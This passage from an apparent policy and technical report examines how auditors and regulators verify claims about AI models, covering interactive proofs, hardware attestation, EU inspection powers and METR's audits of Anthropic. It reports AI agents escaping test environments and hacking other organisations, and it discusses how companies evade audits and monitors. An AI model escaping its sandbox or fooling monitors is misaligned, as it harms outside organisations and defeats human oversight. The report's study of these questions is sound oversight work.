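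The lender does not have to send every decision. It can state the total number of acceptances in the sample, split the sample in half and state the number in each half before it learns which half the auditor will pick. The auditor then picks one at random, and they repeat the process on that half until a single application is left, which the auditor evaluates. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must be false too, so some sequences of picks lead to a false decision.

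This is an exception to the usual trade-off, because the auditor saves work without assuming that the owner's claims are true. But the proof requires the auditor to have access to the real model. If the auditor's 119 queries go to an API that the lender controls, the lender can return answers that match its false claims. The model must also stay the same throughout, and any later change requires a new proof. An auditor who holds the weights avoids the risk of false answers, but running the model may then take so little work that the lender's help is unnecessary. The method is more useful when judging the outputs takes a lot of work, for example when experts have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are harmful.

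### Why generated inputs save more, and what they cost

With data from real people, the auditor evaluates only a few cases but still has to collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can reduce the number of fresh cases below the order of 1/g², except when the rate in question is close to 0 or 1. If the owner collected the cases, the auditor could not tell a fair sample from a selected one.

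A program that generates artificial applications solves this problem. It makes each application from a string of random digits, so the auditor can send the lender short instructions for producing 400 such strings. To check application 317, the auditor can generate it themselves and know that the lender has not replaced it. They have to generate only the 20 or so applications they check.

Several auditors can also rely on the same evaluation by the owner. Everyone first fixes the model, the generator and the questions, then takes the random digits from a future lottery. The owner evaluates the model once on the resulting cases. Any number of auditors can then verify the owner's claims with a few evaluations each, as long as nobody can influence the lottery and each auditor keeps their spot checks unpredictable.

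The proof then applies only to the artificial applicants. Let τ be the total variation distance between artificial and real applicants. An overall acceptance rate can be wrong by up to τ, but the rate within a group that makes up a share β of the artificial applicants can be wrong by up to:

2τ/(β − τ)

If τ is 0.02, the limit is about 0.08 when group B makes up half of the applicants and 0.50 when it makes up a tenth. In the second case, the proof gives almost no information about how the lender actually treats group B. The protocols do not measure τ, and measuring it may require many real cases, which would use up much of the saving.

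The protocol may also need more evaluations when people judge the outputs, because the owner's judges and the auditor's may disagree in good faith. If they disagree about 1% of a chatbot's answers, the auditor has to allow for this on both sides, which reduces the usable part of a 0.05 gap to 0.03. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor's evaluations rise from 20 to about 56 and the owner's from 400 to about 1,100. At 2.5% disagreement, no usable gap remains and the protocol no longer guarantees anything.

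### Proving a property without revealing the model

Interactive proofs of this kind do not establish which model the platform is running. A cryptographic commitment can tie the platform to one model. The platform publishes a short code calculated from its weights, and it cannot later produce different weights that match the code. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the auditor that a statement about the committed model is true, without revealing the weights.

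The lender would first publish its commitment. The auditor would then choose the applications, so that the lender could not prepare a model for them. The lender would return the decisions with a proof that the committed model had produced them, or prove only that the gap between the groups was below 0.05. Confidential-PROFITT provides proofs of this kind for the fair training of decision trees, FairProof for the fairness of neural networks, and ZKAudit for audits of a model and its training data. All of them need the platform's cooperation, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their work on secret labelled data.

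Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computation than running the model. According to Cai and colleagues, the overhead is substantial for large language models, so they are more realistic for a lender's scoring model than for a chatbot.

A valid proof can also support a misleading conclusion. Couteau and colleagues point out that the proofs in most of this research show that a platform calculated correctly, but the platform may still choose the data, the fairness measure or the training settings. A lender could truthfully prove a gap of zero on an unrepresentative dataset even if the gap among its real applicants is 0.10.

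As with disclosed weights, the committed model may not be the one the lender uses on customers. To rule this out, the lender could attach a proof to every decision, so that applicants could check that it was made with the committed model. The lender would have to pay for each proof, and applicants would also need to check that it had entered their details correctly. Alternatively, an inspector could compare the commitment with the software on the lender's servers.

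### Using secure hardware to identify the running model

Secure hardware can link the audited model to the one in use with less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor where a program can run without interference from the computer's owner. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a code from the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the code with a key from the manufacturer. If the auditor recorded the code for the model it examined, a customer's software can check that the service reports the same code, and the weights can stay secret.

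Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, the service produced 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with protection and 971 without, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was 15%. The researchers consider this protection the most robust technical answer to model substitution, because the provider can no longer pass a test by recognising it.

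The customer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the platform, and trust that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area. The platform must agree to use the hardware, and outsiders must be able to inspect the surrounding software, because otherwise they cannot know what the signed code stands for. The guarantee covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the lender rejects some applicants before their applications reach the attested model, the audit will miss those rejections even though the attestation is correct.

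### When an auditor is dishonest

All these checks assume that the auditor wants to know the truth. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit in which some of the auditors secretly work for the platform.

One proposed method is meant for auditors, such as hospitals or employers, who each hold too few cases to audit a language model alone and cannot share them for privacy reasons. Each auditor queries the model and reports only four numbers: how many cases it sent from each of the two groups being compared, and how many of those the model accepted. Adding up these numbers across auditors gives the same gap in acceptance rates that one auditor with all the cases would find, however different the auditors' cases are.

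It also lets one dishonest auditor change the verdict. Suppose the honest auditors of the lender together report 300 acceptances out of 500 applicants in group A and 250 out of 500 in group B. Another auditor invents 56 applicants from group B and reports that the lender accepted them all. Group B's acceptance rate becomes 306/556, or just over 0.55, and the gap falls from 0.10 to slightly under the permitted 0.05. The lender has answered every query truthfully, so comparing its answers across channels would not expose the invented applicants.

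Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence against dishonest auditors, because an honest auditor with unusual cases would also submit an unusual report. In the researchers' test with online comments about Christians and Muslims, 20 honest auditors had very different cases, and two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair model pass.

The AUDITOPUS system divides the audit into rounds and fixes the number of queries each auditor can report in a round. It then compares each auditor's reports with their earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same set of cases every time, so their results stay fairly steady. Results vary more when a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting their numbers to cancel out everyone else's, and the other auditors give those reports less weight. In tests with two datasets and two language models, this reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average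 compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. Verdicts on models close to the limit were harder to protect because a small shift can change them.

The tests assume that dishonest auditors work for the platform but do not coordinate, which is optimistic if the same company is paying all of them. An auditor who told the same moderate lie in every round would also look consistent, so the limit on queries per round might be the only protection against such an auditor. The system also assumes that someone has approved each auditor's identity, that the honest auditors' cases together represent the model's users, and that the platform cannot recognise the auditors' queries.

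## Legal rights to inspect models and data

A platform cannot lawfully refuse an inspector who has a statutory right to see its records and servers, though it can decline to supply a cryptographic proof or run its model on attested hardware. Le Merrer and Tredan want such inspection powers to back the disclosures that auditors rely on.

Suppose the lender tells a regulator that it makes all its decisions with a linear classifier that uses only income, debts and years in employment. The regulator can first demand training records, change logs and messages between engineers. These are better evidence than the declaration because people wrote them before the audit and for other purposes. A message about "the new neural network", for example, could disprove the declaration. The regulator can then question employees separately, so that a false story holds up only if they all give the same account.

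An inspector can copy the model from the server that handles customers' applications and check that it has three weights and a cut-off. The copy shows only what was on that server at that moment. The lender might load another model after the visit, or send some applications to a different machine. The inspector should also collect decision letters directly from applicants and compare them with the copied model's decisions. If the decisions match, an auditor can use the efficient methods for linear classifiers without relying on the lender's claim about the model class.

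### When lying to a regulator pays

Inspectors can visit only some companies, so the law also has to make false statements unprofitable for the rest. Let p be the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a false declaration, F the fine, and G the lender's gain from lying. If the lender cares only about money, lying does not pay when:

p × F > G

Suppose the lender would have to spend €1.5 million on replacing its model if it told the truth. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading an authority. For a lender with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine is €7.5 million. As in the earlier example, the regulator inspects one lender in ten, and its inspectors catch nine out of ten false declarations at the lenders they inspect. Then p is 0.09 and the expected fine is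 €675,000, which is less than the cost of replacing the model, so the lender does better by lying. To deter it, the regulator would have to inspect more than 22% of lenders, or the law would have to allow a fine of more than €16.7 million.

If a lender that is caught must also replace the model, it keeps the gain only by avoiding detection. The condition then becomes p × (F + G) > G, which lowers the required p from 0.20 to about 0.17.

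For a large company, a fine capped at 1% of annual turnover and a p of 0.09 deter only lies worth less than 0.09% of a year's turnover, and the actual fine may be well below the cap. However, regulators don't have to choose companies at random, and a complaint or a whistleblower can greatly raise p for a company that is lying. Its managers may also fear a scandal more than a fine. Deterrence does little to prevent honest mistakes unless the law also fines negligence, which gives companies a reason to check their own statements.

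Facebook made a false technical statement to the European Commission during the 2014 review of its purchase of WhatsApp. It said that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would link them. The Commission concluded that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than half the maximum of 1% of turnover, and left the merger in place. WhatsApp's announcement had alerted the Commission, which might otherwise never have discovered the false statement.

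### Powers over very large platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The powers below all apply in December 2026, but they don't cover ordinary lenders.

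Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. The auditors' fee must not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditors, so Cen and Alur would call them external auditors rather than third-party auditors.

Article 40 allows regulators to demand data and explanations of how a platform designed and tested its algorithms. It also gives approved researchers access to unpublished data to study risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. A delegated regulation that took effect in October 2025 sets out the procedure. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing them would seriously endanger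 security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides, so the platform can't veto a request by citing trade secrets.

A researcher with a legal right of access still depends on the platform to extract the correct data. That right would not by itself have corrected the faults that Bekavac and Mayer found in the official research interfaces, but it gives the regulator grounds to act on a comparison like theirs.

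The Commission can go further under Article 69, which allows its officials to enter a platform's premises, examine records, question staff and demand explanations of its algorithms on the spot. Under Article 72, it can also order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep relevant documents. The retention order partly addresses the concern that advance notice gives a company time to remove evidence, because deleting those documents then becomes an offence in itself. Under Article 74, fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA and 1% for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

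### What a regulator could demand from the lender

The EU's AI Act covers the lender more directly. It classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope points out. Under the current text of Article 74 on the Commission's website, a bank's financial supervisor normally oversees its credit model. The supervisor has full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for that task.

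Source code is harder to get. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests based on the data and documentation were not enough. Requiring those tests first protects trade secrets and resembles Le Merrer and Tredan's advice to use as little disclosure as an audit allows.

Article 74 does not mention model weights. These may be stored in a separate file from the source code, and a lender could dispute whether access to the source code includes them.

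The authority can also test the system without announcing itself. The EU's general regulation on product checks, which the AI Act applies to AI, allows unannounced inspections and lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they may use both powers remotely. A supervisor could therefore apply for loans as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those the lender gives to official queries. That would be a more direct way than reading the code to deal with a platform that can recognise its auditor.

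These powers have little to enforce for now, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems just before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems like the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. A grace period also exempts many systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design changes significantly.

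Applicants already have a narrower right under EU data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and of how it used their data. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An explanation of one decision cannot reveal the gap between groups.

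### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since a one-year grace period ended on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Lawyers may answer on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is misleading. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

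Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's employees can access. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so the developer cannot study their queries and prepare answers.

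Access to the hosting infrastructure is the most useful item for an auditor who doubts that the disclosed weights are the ones in use, because evaluators can look for the weights on the machines that serve the public instead of accepting a copy. However, the developer gets advance notice, since the request for access must state its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Switching off the logs hides the evaluators' queries but doesn't remove this notice.

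Articles 91 and 92 do not include a right to enter premises. The Digital Omnibus created one in Article 75a, but only for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. Under Article 75, these are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems within the very large platforms covered by the DSA. During an inspection, officials may copy records, seal rooms and record employees' answers. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. While the EU's governments were negotiating these powers, Agence Europe compared them to those in competition law.

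Officials can inspect only premises in the EU, which is a serious limit when a developer keeps its engineers and servers in California. They may also need a judge's permission to enter. The judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but is not allowed to ask for the AI Office's file.

Under Article 75a, a company may ignore a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer questions put by formal decision, and under Article 75c the AI Office can impose repeated penalty payments until the company answers. For models, Article 101 sets higher fines and covers negligent as well as intentional breaches.

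| | Very large platforms (DSA) | General-purpose models (AI Act) | AI systems under the AI Office (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | After a formal decision | Yes | After a formal decision |
| Access to the algorithm or model | Yes | Yes, including weights | Yes |
| Entry to premises | Yes | Not under Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, within the EU |
| Highest fine for misleading answers | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

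If the chance of detection is again 9%, a fine at the 3% ceiling for models would deter lies worth up to 0.27% of a developer's turnover. The real chance may be lower, because regulators may lack the skills to spot a false technical statement. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

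The AI Office can hire outside experts, and under Article 75a it can charge a company that breaks the rules for the full cost of the investigation. But the independence rules may reduce the supply of experts. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers in the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

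### How the EU has used its powers

The DSA has the longer enforcement record. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X, formerly Twitter, to hand over internal documents about its recommendation algorithm, keep records of future changes to it, and give officials access to some of its technical interfaces. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission nevertheless approved X's compliance plan in July 2026 (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

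Larger fines have followed for other failings. The Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to control the sale of illegal and unsafe products, according to Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*.

A case against Meta shows how compulsory disclosures can become evidence. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission accuses the company of doing too little about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission points out that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The reports Meta was required to write now help to show that it knew about the problem. The findings are provisional, and Meta can still reply.

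Enforcement of the AI Act has not gone beyond requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies had received them by 1 September.

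The first hard case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

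*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So the Commission has so far relied on what the two companies told it, though they now face fines if they mislead it.

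The AI Act may also not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, regulators would have strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones over models still in the laboratory.

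Three organisations and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell raise a more general weakness in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They observe that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a developer used and what its safety tests found. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal power to do much of this, so it mainly needs staff, equipment and the will to use them. It has at least begun to threaten stronger measures. In September a spokesperson said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

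### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US government has relied more on bargaining and on powers that Congress did not design for AI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Developers that saw this may not feel free to refuse access.

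Such leverage can give officials access to a model faster than a European procedure can, but it leaves outsiders with little to rely on. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government would not disclose how its testing framework works, so outsiders cannot tell which of a developer's statements officials have checked, or how.

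The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it has used this power against both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the agency polices deceptive business practices, a false public statement about a model can itself be a violation. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison.

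Mills notes that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in September 2026, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. That would be a heavy penalty for a small developer but a light one for a company with tens of billions in revenue, which would face a far larger fine under the EU's 3% rule.

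Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts more of the risk of lying on individuals. It allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make social media and search companies demonstrate their algorithms while its staff watch remotely. Knowingly giving Ofcom false information is a crime that can lead to prison, and senior managers can be liable too. An engineer or manager who could go to prison for lying may refuse to lie even if the company would profit. But a demonstration is a poor substitute for an inspection, because the company prepares it and might show a different version of the algorithm from the one its users see. The Act also does not cover lenders.

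### Rotterdam's welfare model

Freedom-of-information laws sometimes give outsiders the same access as a regulator. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were likely to be breaking the rules, and investigated people with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, requested the files and published the results with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city released its code, the list of inputs and eventually the model. It also left training data in the files by mistake, so part of what the journalists learned did not come from a legal right.

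The model used 315 inputs, including the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' opinions of how well the person could influence others. With the model on their own computers, the journalists could invent welfare recipients, change one detail at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score.

Nobody outside the city could have done this by querying the model, because the public had no query access. An auditor with that access would still have needed the list of inputs to write a realistic case, and would have learned nothing about the people in the training data. The city had already investigated all 12,707 of these people, and they were not necessarily typical of everyone on welfare. The model could therefore have learned from the choices of earlier investigators as well as from real differences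 in behaviour.

Rotterdam was unusually open. Other European authorities refused similar requests from Lighthouse, often arguing that people could use the details to cheat the system. This objection is weaker for a retired model than for one in use, and Rotterdam had stopped using its model before the journalists published. Freedom-of-information laws also seldom apply to private companies such as the lender. Even when an authority releases a model file, the file doesn't prove that the same version scored real people. The journalists could have checked this only with some recipients' original records and scores.

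## How far audits of frontier AI developers rest on company statements

Few outsiders who evaluate frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, have a legal right to see inside them. Most depend on what the developer agrees to provide, usually under a private contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the developer can then influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns from it.

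### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts that a developer can grant separately: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Even black-box access to a frontier model can include more than a customer gets. The developer may show the evaluator the reasoning the model writes before it answers, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or supply a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. Without these, an evaluator who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the ability.

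A developer can give an auditor information about a model's training data, deployment, safeguards and internal tests. Its account of those tests might be a bare assurance, a description of methods and sample sizes, or full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can only decide whether to believe such an assurance. Transcripts would show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the developer had set the test up badly.

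Evaluators have often had little time to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. If testing lasts longer, the developer may change the model before releasing it, and the results would then describe an older version.

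Time, documents and access to the weights can't fully substitute for one another. Evaluators with only a week will not get through a large pile of documents, and even complete documents may not reveal a hidden trigger that would be much easier to find with access to the weights.

### What the EU code treats as appropriate

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but it does not spell out what kind of access is appropriate. It says only that the word can refer to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these standards:

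| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Queries, visible reasoning, versions without safeguards | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Also activations, gradients, the filters themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and left out | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown |
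| Developer's own tests | General statements | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Business days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

This is their reading of the code, and they warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. Calling AL2 the state of the art also overstates industry practice, because the examples they give are single forms of access that companies offered on separate occasions, some as early as 2022. As of January 2026, they knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days or told them more about its training data than AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model either.

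### What evaluators received in 2026

In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not get the quick upper limit it wanted on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because "a small amount" of further evidence from Anthropic suggested so.

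For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, half the period the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It could see the model's reasoning and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Within three months, METR had gone from relying mostly on its own tests to relying mostly on the company's data. When a model is too capable for the evaluator's tests to measure, even unlimited queries may not reduce that dependence.

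METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting production. METR has not verified the patches, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for them.

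The arrangement with the deepest access began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with almost the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

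### Four levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence their findings deserve.

At AAL-1, described as the best of current practice, the auditor mainly examines one system and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. The material could include the model's internals, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Assessing the whole company matters because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released, and because tests of the model do not show who is allowed to switch off its safeguards.

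An auditor at AAL-2 cannot rule out determined deception by the company. AAL-3 requires the auditor to rely on fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the company really runs the weights it disclosed, that its records are complete and that it has no hidden training runs. Zero-knowledge proofs could verify some of this but take too much computation for large models. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves, which let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing its secrets, still require all parties to be online at the same time. The organisational arrangements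 are no more advanced. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for auditors, a body that audits the auditors, and pilot projects for the two highest levels.

They also propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true, which would suit any grey-box audit. An auditor of the lender, for example, would certify a gap of 0.05 only while the lender uses a linear classifier. The paper's contributors include employees of METR and other evaluators, who have an interest in greater demand for audits, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

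### Why more disclosure can mean more reliance or less

Brundage and colleagues expect deeper access to make auditors less reliant on the company, while Le Merrer and Tredan associate more disclosure with more reliance on it. The two views are compatible because a company can disclose a fact without letting anyone check it.

If a developer says it uses a fifth of its computing power for safety research, an auditor who simply repeats that claim relies entirely on the developer. The auditor can rely on the developer far less by reading the computers' job records and questioning engineers about a random sample of jobs, though the developer's staff still decided which jobs to label as safety research.

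A large disclosure in a short evaluation can leave an auditor more dependent on the company's statements. METR would have had to complete about 21 benchmarks a day to rerun all 212 for Mythos 5.1 in ten business days, so a spot check would be more realistic. If 21 of the scores were wrong, rerunning 27 benchmarks chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A spot check still requires access to the model and enough time to tell a false score from ordinary variation between runs.

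### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example of an audit with inside access. It estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Nobody could estimate this by querying a public model, because much of the evidence concerns unreleased models and the work of Anthropic's staff.

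The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the audit from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data, which included measures of training, computing power, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

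| Subject | What METR could do | What still came from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Calculate the trend and vary the method | Scores of internal models |
| Causes of the acceleration | Question staff and compare their accounts with data | The data and the accounts |
| Claims in the August risk report | Compare the public and private versions | Figures in the private version |
| Division of computing power between capabilities and safety | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped this check | Any statement on the subject |

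METR also made one comparison using models from all developers, not just Anthropic, and the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. So the outside data support some acceleration but leave its size uncertain.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also use more computing power for experiments. In one version of the argument, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. METR saw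 evidence on what limits Anthropic's research that might help settle the disagreement, but could not publish the details.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

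*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version Anthropic kept private was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

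METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reads its results as showing that the company had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The statement may have been literally true, but it understated how close the company was to the threshold, and only a reader of both versions could have noticed.

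This finding depends less on Anthropic's honesty than the overall estimate does, because even if the private figures were wrong, the public version left out uncertainty that the company had expressed in private. An earlier review also required little trust. METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and asked imprecise questions. An evaluator can spot such weak reasoning without verifying the underlying data.

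### Redactions and the public's view of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

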